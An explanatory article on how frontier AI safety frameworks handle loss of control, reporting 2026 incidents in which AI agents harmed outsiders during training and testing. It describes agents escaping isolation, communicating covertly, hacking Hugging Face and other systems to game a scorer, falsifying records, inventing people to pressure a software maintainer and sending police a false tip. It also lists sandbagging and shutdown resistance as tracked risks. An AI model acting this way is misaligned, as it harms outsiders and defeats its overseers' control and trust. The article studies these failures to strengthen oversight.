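# Loss-of-control requirements in frontier AI safety frameworks, from training to release

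## What loss of control means and what a frontier safety framework does

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Several developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, track it as a severe risk alongside help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They set out their approach in a frontier safety framework, a published document that states which severe risks a developer tracks, at what point they become serious, and what the developer will then do. Twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models.

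The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and most of their requirements took effect when a company released a model to the public. But a model that runs code and uses tools can do unwanted things while its developer is still training or testing it. This happened at more than one company in 2026, and developers have since extended their rules to cover training and testing.

### What the phrase covers

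People use "loss of control" for very different events. In the mildest, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) takes a single action its user forbade, somebody notices, and the user stops it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, mentions a coding system that wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. This did real damage, but nobody had to overcome resistance from the system to regain control.

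A lasting failure of oversight is worse. The system keeps acting while people cannot see what it does or cannot correct it, perhaps because it is running on machines that nobody monitors. Recovery is still possible, though it may be slow and expensive. In an irreversible loss, no one can regain control.

These cases differ in how long the failure lasts and whether people can undo it. The amount of harm is a separate matter, since one forbidden command on a power grid could do more damage than a month of unsupervised but harmless activity. Stix and colleagues tried to capture both dimensions, which they call persistence and severity. They drew 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They then sorted outcomes into "deviation" (below about $1.4 billion of damage, a line adapted from a United States national risk assessment),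 "bounded" loss of control (great damage, difficult but possible to contain) and "strict" loss of control (maximal and permanent, such as human extinction). Since they used the same economic estimate for both dimensions, their graph ranks scenarios by the size of the damage and cannot distinguish a short disaster from a slow one.

Whether the small cases count as loss of control depends on the definition. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, a case counts if people cannot reliably direct a model, and Stix and colleagues point out that an agent cheating on a test arguably qualifies already. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, prefers the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it be "extremely costly or impossible". The deleted database falls well short of that.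 A narrow definition suits Gruetzemacher because he is planning for catastrophes. A developer writing rules for its own training runs has reason to prefer a broad one, because it can study only small failures before a large one happens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports a broad definition for a different reason: if control means setting goals and achieving them, then people can lose some degree of it to systems far below superintelligence.

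Loss of control is also different from misalignment, which is a model's tendency to pursue aims or use means that its developer did not intend. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write that a model that robustly pursues its developer's objectives will stay controllable, but a misaligned one may also stay under control if the safety measures around it are good enough. A developer can therefore work on the model's tendencies or on those safety measures. Uuk and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or resists oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer follow them. A threshold for a single model fits the active kind much better, because it is hard to say which test result would show that a society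 had delegated too much.

Misuse is the other large family of risks in the frameworks. In misuse, a person directs the harm, for example by asking a model for help making a pathogen, whereas in the typical loss-of-control case nobody asked for the harmful result. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) already listed the two separately. They call for different safeguards. To keep bad actors from misusing a model, a developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, screens what users send, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Safeguards against loss of control restrict the model itself, so the developer limits what it can reach and watches what it does. Some cases involve both risks. A person might deliberately tell a model to copy itself and resist shutdown, and that misuse could end with nobody in control of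 the model.

### The parts of a framework

Companies use different terms but usually reason in the same order: risk category, threshold, evaluation, safeguard, decision, disclosure. The "Beta" version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023 and since replaced, is an early and unusually explicit example (OpenAI, 2023).

OpenAI began with four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Loss of control fell somewhat indirectly under autonomy, because OpenAI introduced autonomy first as an aid to large-scale misuse and then as a precondition for a model copying itself to outside the company.

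Each category had four levels, from low to critical, each with a described ability as its threshold. In autonomy, a "medium" model could chain actions and acquire resources, for instance by renting a cloud server. A "high" model could carry out open-ended machine-learning work on a company's real codebase. A "critical" model could survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal instruction, get its own weights past the security then in place, or conduct AI research with full autonomy.

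OpenAI planned to use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, to determine which level a model had reached. It would run them before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) had more than doubled. It would test versions specially tuned to reveal the worst case, then add safeguards and repeat the tests, giving every model one risk score before mitigation and another after it.

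OpenAI would deploy a model only if its second score was "medium" or below, and would develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. To disclose the results, OpenAI committed to keeping an updated scorecard.

The later steps depend on which risk categories a company tracks, because a category it does not track has no threshold for a test result to cross. In METR's December 2025 table, only three of the twelve frameworks (Google DeepMind's, Naver's and xAI's) name loss of control or misalignment as a category. Another five (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Magic's, Microsoft's and Amazon's) cover it indirectly, through related capabilities such as automated AI research or autonomous replication. The version of Meta's framework that METR read tracked only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

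Vague wording can make the later steps of a framework fail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept them. A company that adopted every best practice of its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent.

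### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A threshold can concern what a model can do (a capability) or what it tends to do (a propensity). In an invented example, a model crosses a capability threshold if, given a test network and no human help, it copies its own weights to a second computer and restarts itself there in at least one of twenty attempts. In another invented example, a model crosses a propensity threshold if it works around an access restriction more than once in 1,000 ordinary programming tasks where the restriction blocks the quickest solution. A model may cross either threshold without the other, since a very capable model might respect every restriction, and a less capable one might constantly ignore restrictions but fail at what it attempts.

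METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Applying these thresholds does not require knowing what a model "wants", because its tendencies hardly matter if it cannot do the dangerous thing. One success in a test is also enough to prove an ability, provided the testers try hard enough to draw it out. But once a model has the ability, the threshold no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones, and the argument for safety has to rest on containment, monitoring, or evidence about how the model tends to behave.

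That last sort of evidence is hard to get. If a model breaks a rule once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss it about nine times in ten, yet a company that gives the model a million tasks should expect around a hundred breaches. The test must also resemble real work, because it is meant to show what the model does when nobody has staged the situation. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, covering systems available up to mid-2025, and judged that the evidence overall made loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence's quality and direction rather than a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, but it remained unclear whether the models were deceiving in pursuit of a goal or matching patterns in artificial prompts. No study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use, and responsible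 researchers may never be able to run a study that would score high for the most dangerous properties.

Some developers have set propensity thresholds anyway. METR quotes one from xAI, which accepted a model for deployment if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. That threshold is lenient, but it does limit behaviour. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) lists misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion as the ingredients of loss of control, and breaks them down into 13 measurable aspects. This suggests that developers need both capability and propensity thresholds, because a capability threshold alone doesn't cover motive.

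### The stages of a model's life

A model can only affect what it can reach, whatever its tendencies, and its reach changes a good deal between the start of training and public release. The arrangements below are typical, but they vary by company and by individual run.

| Stage | What happens | What the model can typically reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection | Very little: it produces predictions, and no tools act on them |
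| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts tasks, and training software adjusts it according to scores | Code, files and tools on computers that should be isolated, sometimes with limited internet access |
| Evaluation | Testers measure abilities and tendencies, sometimes with safeguards off | Test networks, practice targets and whatever tools help to show its full ability |
| Internal deployment | Staff use the model for real work | Company code and data, computing clusters, sometimes the systems that train its successors |
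| Public release | Outside people and organisations use the model | Whatever customers connect to it, under the developer's usage controls |

The stages overlap. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and may evaluate one while training continues. Staff may already be using a model that will be trained further.

The danger does not rise steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. A released model reaches far more people, many of whom will try to misuse it, but the model that a company's own engineers use may have wider permissions than any customer would grant. Stix and colleagues advise decision-makers to look at three things outside the model: where people use it, what resources it has for affecting the world, and what it is authorised to do. They count AI research and development as a high-stakes setting, along with the military and critical infrastructure,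 so by their standard internal deployment at an AI company is high-stakes from the first day. An evaluation of hacking ability may also combine strong tools with disabled safeguards, which is a sensible way to measure ability but makes any failure of the model's isolation more dangerous.

### The first policies, and why they centred on release

METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The UK government encouraged frontier developers to publish their own in late October, days before it hosted the AI Safety Summit. In guidance under the heading *Responsible capability scaling*, it recommended fixing risk thresholds in advance and warned that developing a high-risk system could do harm even without release, if the system leaked, was stolen, or caused damage during internal deployment. OpenAI published its Beta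 framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the next spring.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to this practice by signing the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more have joined since. They agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to name thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep a risk below its threshold. They would assess risks before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate".

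That August, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three detailed policies that existed before Seoul, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 2025 edition covers twelve companies and tracks nine elements. In their written policies, all twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development.

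The working requirements came to centre on release largely because of the risks the frameworks were written to address. METR lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the most common concerns. Harm from weapons and cyberattacks usually requires a malicious user, and such users do not ordinarily have access to a model until its developer lets outsiders in. The favoured safeguards, such as refusals and filters on user requests, also apply at that point. Release is also a convenient point for a rule because it is a single decision with a date and a finished model to examine, whereas a training run produces a stream of checkpoints with no natural moment to stop and decide.

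When early frameworks did restrict training, the aim was often to prevent theft of the model's weights. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would pause the training of a sufficiently capable model until its security standard was in place. The Emirati company G42 would restrict deployment if it could not achieve the deployment safeguards, and pause development if it could not achieve the security safeguards. Such rules were meant to keep outsiders away from the weights, though some of the same security may also hamper a model trying to get out.

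OpenAI's 2023 rule came closer to addressing the problem because it forbade further development of a model at the "critical" level of autonomy. But a model could reach that level by being able to get past the company's existing security, and an evaluation can only detect that ability once the model has it.

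## Why a model can cause harm before it is released

A rule that takes effect at release cannot prevent harm a model does earlier, and it never applies to a model its developer uses only internally. METR described this problem in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), when most frameworks and most outside testing still focused on the weeks before release.

A company that merely possesses a powerful model, or uses it internally, may already be putting outsiders at risk. METR compared this with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where society demands strict security long before anyone uses the results. Testing a product before sale makes sense if it mainly endangers its users, which is why carmakers run crash tests and drug companies run clinical trials. The same approach would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious users or mass adoption.

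Three months later, Apollo Research addressed internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). The paper starts from the prediction that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that develop them, and that by 2030 they may match or surpass human abilities. If so, the most capable model at any given time will usually be one that the public cannot use and may not know about.

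### Four routes to harm

Between them, METR and Apollo describe four routes by which an unreleased model could cause harm: theft, internal use, unauthorised action during training or testing, and its part in building a successor. These routes rest on different assumptions, so evidence for one may have little bearing on another.

Even a model that never misbehaves can cause harm before release if someone steals its weights. The thief must want the weights enough to attack the company, get past its security, and then be able to run the model and do damage with it. The developer could not shut down the stolen copy. METR pointed out that this risk is also unusually hard to reverse, because the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist, even if the company withdraws the model from its staff or customers.

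In 2026 Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new base model while it strengthened its defences against theft, according to a Reuters report on the company's stock-market filing, carried by CNA. News of an intrusion at the company came days after the filing. *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, attributes the attack to another AI and describes how the intruder reached sales, human-resources and IT systems. According to the same report, Anthropic said that model weights, source code and users' messages were untouched. Attackers can evidently get into an AI company's systems, but this case is no evidence that they can steal model weights.

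Internal use becomes dangerous when a model has wide permissions and weaker safeguards than it would have for outside customers, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* expects both inside AI companies. An employee would need only bad intentions or bad judgement to misuse such a model, whether for ideological or practical reasons. METR doubted that society wants a few individuals to decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. A misaligned model, meaning one with an aim its developer did not intend, might also sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or recruit human supporters through persuasion or coercion, if it were skilled enough to do so without anybody noticing in time.

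METR devoted one sentence to unauthorised action during training or testing, noting that the risks from misaligned models could arise even while a developer was training or fine-tuning them. METR had in mind models with aims of their own, but a model can take unauthorised action without such aims. It needs only tools, a flaw in its isolation, and enough persistence to use whatever it finds to finish its task.

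Finally, a company may use a model to build the next one. A model that writes training code or prepares training data could pass its faults on, or could speed up research until people no longer follow what their systems are doing. This assumes that models do a large share of the work, that human reviewers miss the faults, and that the faults survive later training. This route is the most speculative of the four, but a check at release would also come latest here, because the successor might already exist.

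METR thought pre-release testing was probably still necessary. It also asked developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, to forecast the abilities of planned models, to monitor what models do inside the company, and to disclose more about unreleased models. It conceded that disclosure sometimes reduces security.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

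In 2025, the claim that a model could cause harm before release rested only on argument. The best-documented example came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had not directed them at any outside company.

The behaviour began in training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company started reinforcement learning runs for several research models in May and June. In many of these runs, the agents were not supposed to be able to access the internet or communicate with one another, but some managed to do both. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's technical findings, dates the earliest relevant activity to 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because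 it depended on files the agent could not access. Within days, agents in separate runs were leaving each other notes, and by 26 May some had reached the internet.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. An internal team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know what the messages meant. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the run continued. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, staff repaired the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and then resumed testing.

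The test was ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent must attack practice software and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. On 8 July the company launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, and some of those stuck on the unsolved tasks found a new way to exchange messages. OpenAI calculated that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

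OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

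The agents only wanted a passing score on tasks they could not solve. They had already worked out the answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. But OpenAI says a primary reason was to look up solutions online, though it agrees that many agents continued after they had the answers because they feared the scorer would check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

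The agents still harmed others. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and some private test data ended up in a public dataset. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they also entered an account on another service and an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Between 13 and 19 July, agents targeted OpenAI's own networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

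An internal research model was mainly responsible, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The internal model was of comparable scale, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration among agents. The company never intended to release it, and only a few staff used it. A safeguard that depended on a release decision would therefore never have applied to it, however strict the safeguard was.

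The outside investigation has acknowledged limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, which were so many and so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000 by their estimate, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The events in training were outside the scope of the investigation. The investigators can describe what the agents did and how they reasoned in one week of July, but they can say much less about why training had produced agents like these. According to The Decoder, METR says that explaining this would require investigators to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases.

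### Incidents in tests at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs into three incidents, the earliest from April. In each incident, a different model attacked a different organisation.

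All three happened in hacking exercises run with an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. When Claude encountered real systems, it usually thought they were part of the exercise.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, caused the worst damage. It took credentials from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs, it recognised at some point that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of those systems was at a security company, whose credentials the model then collected and used. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it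 then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Anthropic noted that the newest model had behaved best, but that three uncontrolled cases are too few to establish a trend. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September the company disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access to outside systems.

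On 9 October Anthropic published a report on four milder kinds of unintended behaviour, such as submitting forms without permission and bypassing restrictions on public data. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and wrote that it remembered seeing somebody who matched the description. Anthropic had discovered the cases in late September and judged that their real-world impact was minimal, but a false witness statement in a murder inquiry could have done more harm. The company has since restricted some kinds of internet access during the testing phase of training, so it presumably traced at least part of the problem to that stage.

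The stock-market filing of 26 October mentions four models that reached real systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. In one case, an early version of a model was working on an impossible task when it gained administrator access to an outside party's system, changed the system's settings and read an individual's personal data. A Reuters report carried by CNA called the four failures previously undisclosed. But they may well be the cases from July and September described in more detail, since the number of cases is the same and so is the cause, an internet connection left open by mistake in tests with a partner.

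In the last week of July, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on seven models. Agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

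By subtraction, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about one in five) contained at least one such action. In its review, Anthropic found six runs in 141,006. The two figures are hardly comparable, because AISI was running one very difficult exercise with the internet deliberately open, while Anthropic was counting actual break-ins across all kinds of tests. AISI's runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts for others to use, and later agents found and used them.

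### Which safeguards were missing, and why

| | Internet access | Safeguards not in use | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Forbidden, but agents got around the restriction | Instructions and controls from the public product; monitoring of the agents' reasoning | A security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion |
| Anthropic, from April | Forbidden, but open by mistake | Filters against misuse; live monitoring | A review of old transcripts that began on 23 July |
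| AISI, July | Open on purpose | The developers' filters against cyberattacks; live monitoring built for the test | An alert about unusual outgoing data on 28 July |

Testers left the filters off to find out what a model could do at its most capable, since a model that refuses to attack anything will appear harmless even if it isn't. Developers also use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. But Anthropic accepts that such testing is safe only if the tester has properly contained the model.

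That reason does not apply to monitoring, because a person or program can read a model's work as it happens without necessarily lowering the score. OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning in many reinforcement learning runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations where the break-in occurred. In its account, OpenAI describes this as a gap in coverage and does not justify it. AISI says that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

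Each incident lasted much longer because there was no live monitoring. Anthropic discovered its earliest case about three months after it happened, and neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. AISI's agents were active for about three days, but staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm.

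### A failure of alignment or of security

According to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter whose writers expect AI to change the world gradually, the AI safety community has mostly treated these events as a crisis of alignment, while security professionals have mostly blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. On the first view, something is wrong with the models, and the problem will grow as they learn to hide their reasoning. The disagreement matters for a framework because it affects whether a developer should first change how it trains models or how it confines them.

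OpenAI's findings from training are the best evidence that alignment failed. During a run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings for ways to cheat at an increasing rate. Training then reinforced this behaviour, so to some extent OpenAI taught the agents to do it. Unauthorised communication also became more common during the run.

The agents' recorded reasoning also supports this reading. Some noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but went ahead anyway. One hesitated, then resumed because another agent had told it to go, as if that were permission. Others refused, and a few tried to block the theft of private data.

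Strong evidence supports the security reading too. OpenAI missed warnings for weeks. It later found that the instructions and software surrounding its public product could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. It also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both findings benefit from hindsight because OpenAI designed the test after the incident and improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour might well get further. The hundredfold reduction also only partly supports the security reading, because it came partly from giving the model different instructions, which changed what the model tended to do rather than what it could reach.

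CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Anthropic, by contrast, judged its own three July incidents to be closer to an operational failure. Its models did not have to get past any isolation, had false information about where they were, and kept to the task they had been given. Anthropic thought the models had some excuse for mistaking real systems for simulated ones.

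This fairly describes the internal research model, which stopped. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued in all four runs after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic admits that Mythos 5 also fell short, whatever it believed about its surroundings. AISI's test makes the excuse harder to accept for Mythos 5, because the open connection in that test was intentional and the model invented people to deceive a real person. Some faulty tasks led agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly. Still, AISI cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone.

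AI as Normal Technology takes a middle position that leans towards security. It argues that known techniques of AI control, meaning restrictions and checks outside the model, would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that an extra dollar spent on control will probably do more good than one spent on alignment. But it also argues that control is not a solved problem and that thirty-year-old methods are not enough, because the agents being contained keep improving. The researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) share that worry and say that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents.

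The same writers also admit that they had paid too little attention to the risks of development and evaluation, as opposed to widespread use, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Their admission is significant because they reject the idea that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. It shows that one can accept the case for rules on training and testing without accepting the most alarming predictions about AI.

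We don't seem to need to choose between the two diagnoses of the Hugging Face incident. Effective isolation or monitoring could have stopped the agents, but they could also have stopped themselves if they had been more willing to give up on an impossible task. OpenAI has since changed both its training and its controls. A developer that can fix only one of these quickly should probably fix its controls, because it can test containment and monitoring directly, whereas nobody yet knows how to train a model that can be relied on to stop.

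### How severe the harm was

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. Outsiders lost credentials and some private data, and several organisations had to clean up their systems. The published accounts don't suggest damage close to $1.4 billion, the upper limit of the mildest category used by Stix and colleagues. People regained control by ordinary means, such as stopping the runs, and the developers' accounts describe no agent that resisted being stopped. The Hugging Face case, however, qualifies as a lasting failure of oversight, because hundreds of agents pursued a joint project for days without the knowledge of the company running them.

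An irreversible loss of control would take considerably more. A model would probably have to survive outside its developer's computers, and Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself outside or deliberately tried to escape. Loss of control would also be more likely if the model had a goal that extended beyond the test. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI attributes its agents' behaviour to persistence with their assigned task. OpenAI's agents come closest to an exception. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, although the group's goal was still to pass a test.

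The incidents therefore support one of the four routes much better than the others. They show that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is training or testing it, even if the model has no ambitious goal. Nobody stole a model's weights, and in these accounts no employee misused an unreleased model and no model corrupted its successor. The agents with administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster had reached part of the infrastructure the company uses to develop models, but there is no report that they used it to alter one.

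It is still unclear how often such cases occur. Some known cases were found months later, and only because another company's disclosure had prompted a search. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

Observers also disagree about how much warning there would be before the next, more serious failure. AI as Normal Technology finds some reassurance in the fact that the agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and poor at covering their tracks. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, however, one of the outside investigators called the episode a major warning shot that might be the last.

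In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found minor false entries that AI agents had made in their own records. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not company staff, and had little success. But people rely on the same kind of record to monitor a model, and a more capable agent that learned to falsify it well would be much harder to catch.

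## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its thresholds

OpenAI replaced its 2023 Beta framework with a second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the harm was far below that level. But OpenAI based its thresholds on what a model can do, so a model can cross one long before it harms anyone.

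### Tracked and research categories

Before each deployment that the framework covers, OpenAI measures a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It calls these areas Tracked Categories, and a risk must meet five criteria to be tracked. The ability behind it must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm. That harm must be severe, impossible to cause with the tools available around 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

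Five other abilities are Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds for them. One covers nuclear and radiological weapons. The other four are abilities that could help a model escape its developer's control:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
- Sandbagging means performing differently in a safety test than in real conditions, usually by underperforming on purpose.
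- Autonomous replication and adaptation means surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.
- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers, colluding with the models that monitor it, and planting flaws in safety code.

In the 2023 version, most of this fell under "model autonomy", a full category with four levels. OpenAI split that category up and kept only self-improvement as a Tracked Category, because it did not consider the threat models for the rest mature enough. This is a reasonable ground for delay, since nobody can set a threshold for an ability they cannot measure. But it means the framework requires little when a model shows the abilities closest to loss of control. If OpenAI found that a model could replicate and resist shutdown, the listed response is to make replication a Tracked Category, for which OpenAI would still have to write thresholds.

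The listed responses to long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards apply only if the model has reached a threshold in a Tracked Category. OpenAI would then require a report on its safeguards against misalignment, or a safety argument that holds up against the discovered ability. A model that was very good at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at biology, hacking and AI research would trigger neither requirement. OpenAI could defend this if severe harm always requires one of those three skills, but a model might also cause severe harm by persuading people to act on its behalf.

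OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems persuasion poses need society-wide solutions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

### What High and Critical mean

Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes a known kind of severe harm considerably more likely, and Critical if it creates a new kind with "no ready precedent".

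In cybersecurity, a High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model can, without human help, find zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity and build working attacks on them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

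In self-improvement, a model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two signs of it. The early sign, which OpenAI does not quantify, is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. If OpenAI missed the early sign, research might have to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months before the company could classify the model as Critical.

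The framework's central rule is that a High model must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, but a Critical model must have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The specific requirements vary by category.

| | At High | At Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
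| Cybersecurity | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same |

Cybersecurity is the only category in which the table requires safeguards against a misaligned model at High, and OpenAI does not say how large "large-scale" is. A model that is High in self-improvement triggers only security controls, even though such a model is particularly useful for work on the company's own code. OpenAI explains that High self-improvement is an early milestone, by which the company should have made good progress on the larger investments that Critical will require. The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interprets the table similarly, but qualifies the internal deployment requirement with "probably".

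The right-hand column requires OpenAI to stop development until it has written a standard. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not written one. It noted that none of its models was Critical and that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level.

Version 2 also loosens one rule. The 2023 version barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" after mitigation, but version 2 lets OpenAI release even a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. The old method repeated the capability tests on the safeguarded model. OpenAI called this "flawed", with some justification, since a monitor can make a model safer without making it less capable. But the old method produced a score that outsiders could compare with a limit, whereas release now depends on whether OpenAI judges its safeguards sufficient.

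OpenAI also removed the "low" and "medium" levels because it had not used them in its operations. Mowshowitz objected that these levels had helped people think about how dangerous different models were, even if nobody expected a low or medium rating to stop a release.

### How OpenAI determines the level

OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, each with a preset score that suggests a model has crossed a threshold. If the result is unclear, OpenAI can add expert testing or laboratory studies. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, give it the best available tools, and treat the result as a lower bound on its ability. OpenAI considers the scores, how sound the tests were, and any other evidence it has, so the scores alone don't settle its decision.

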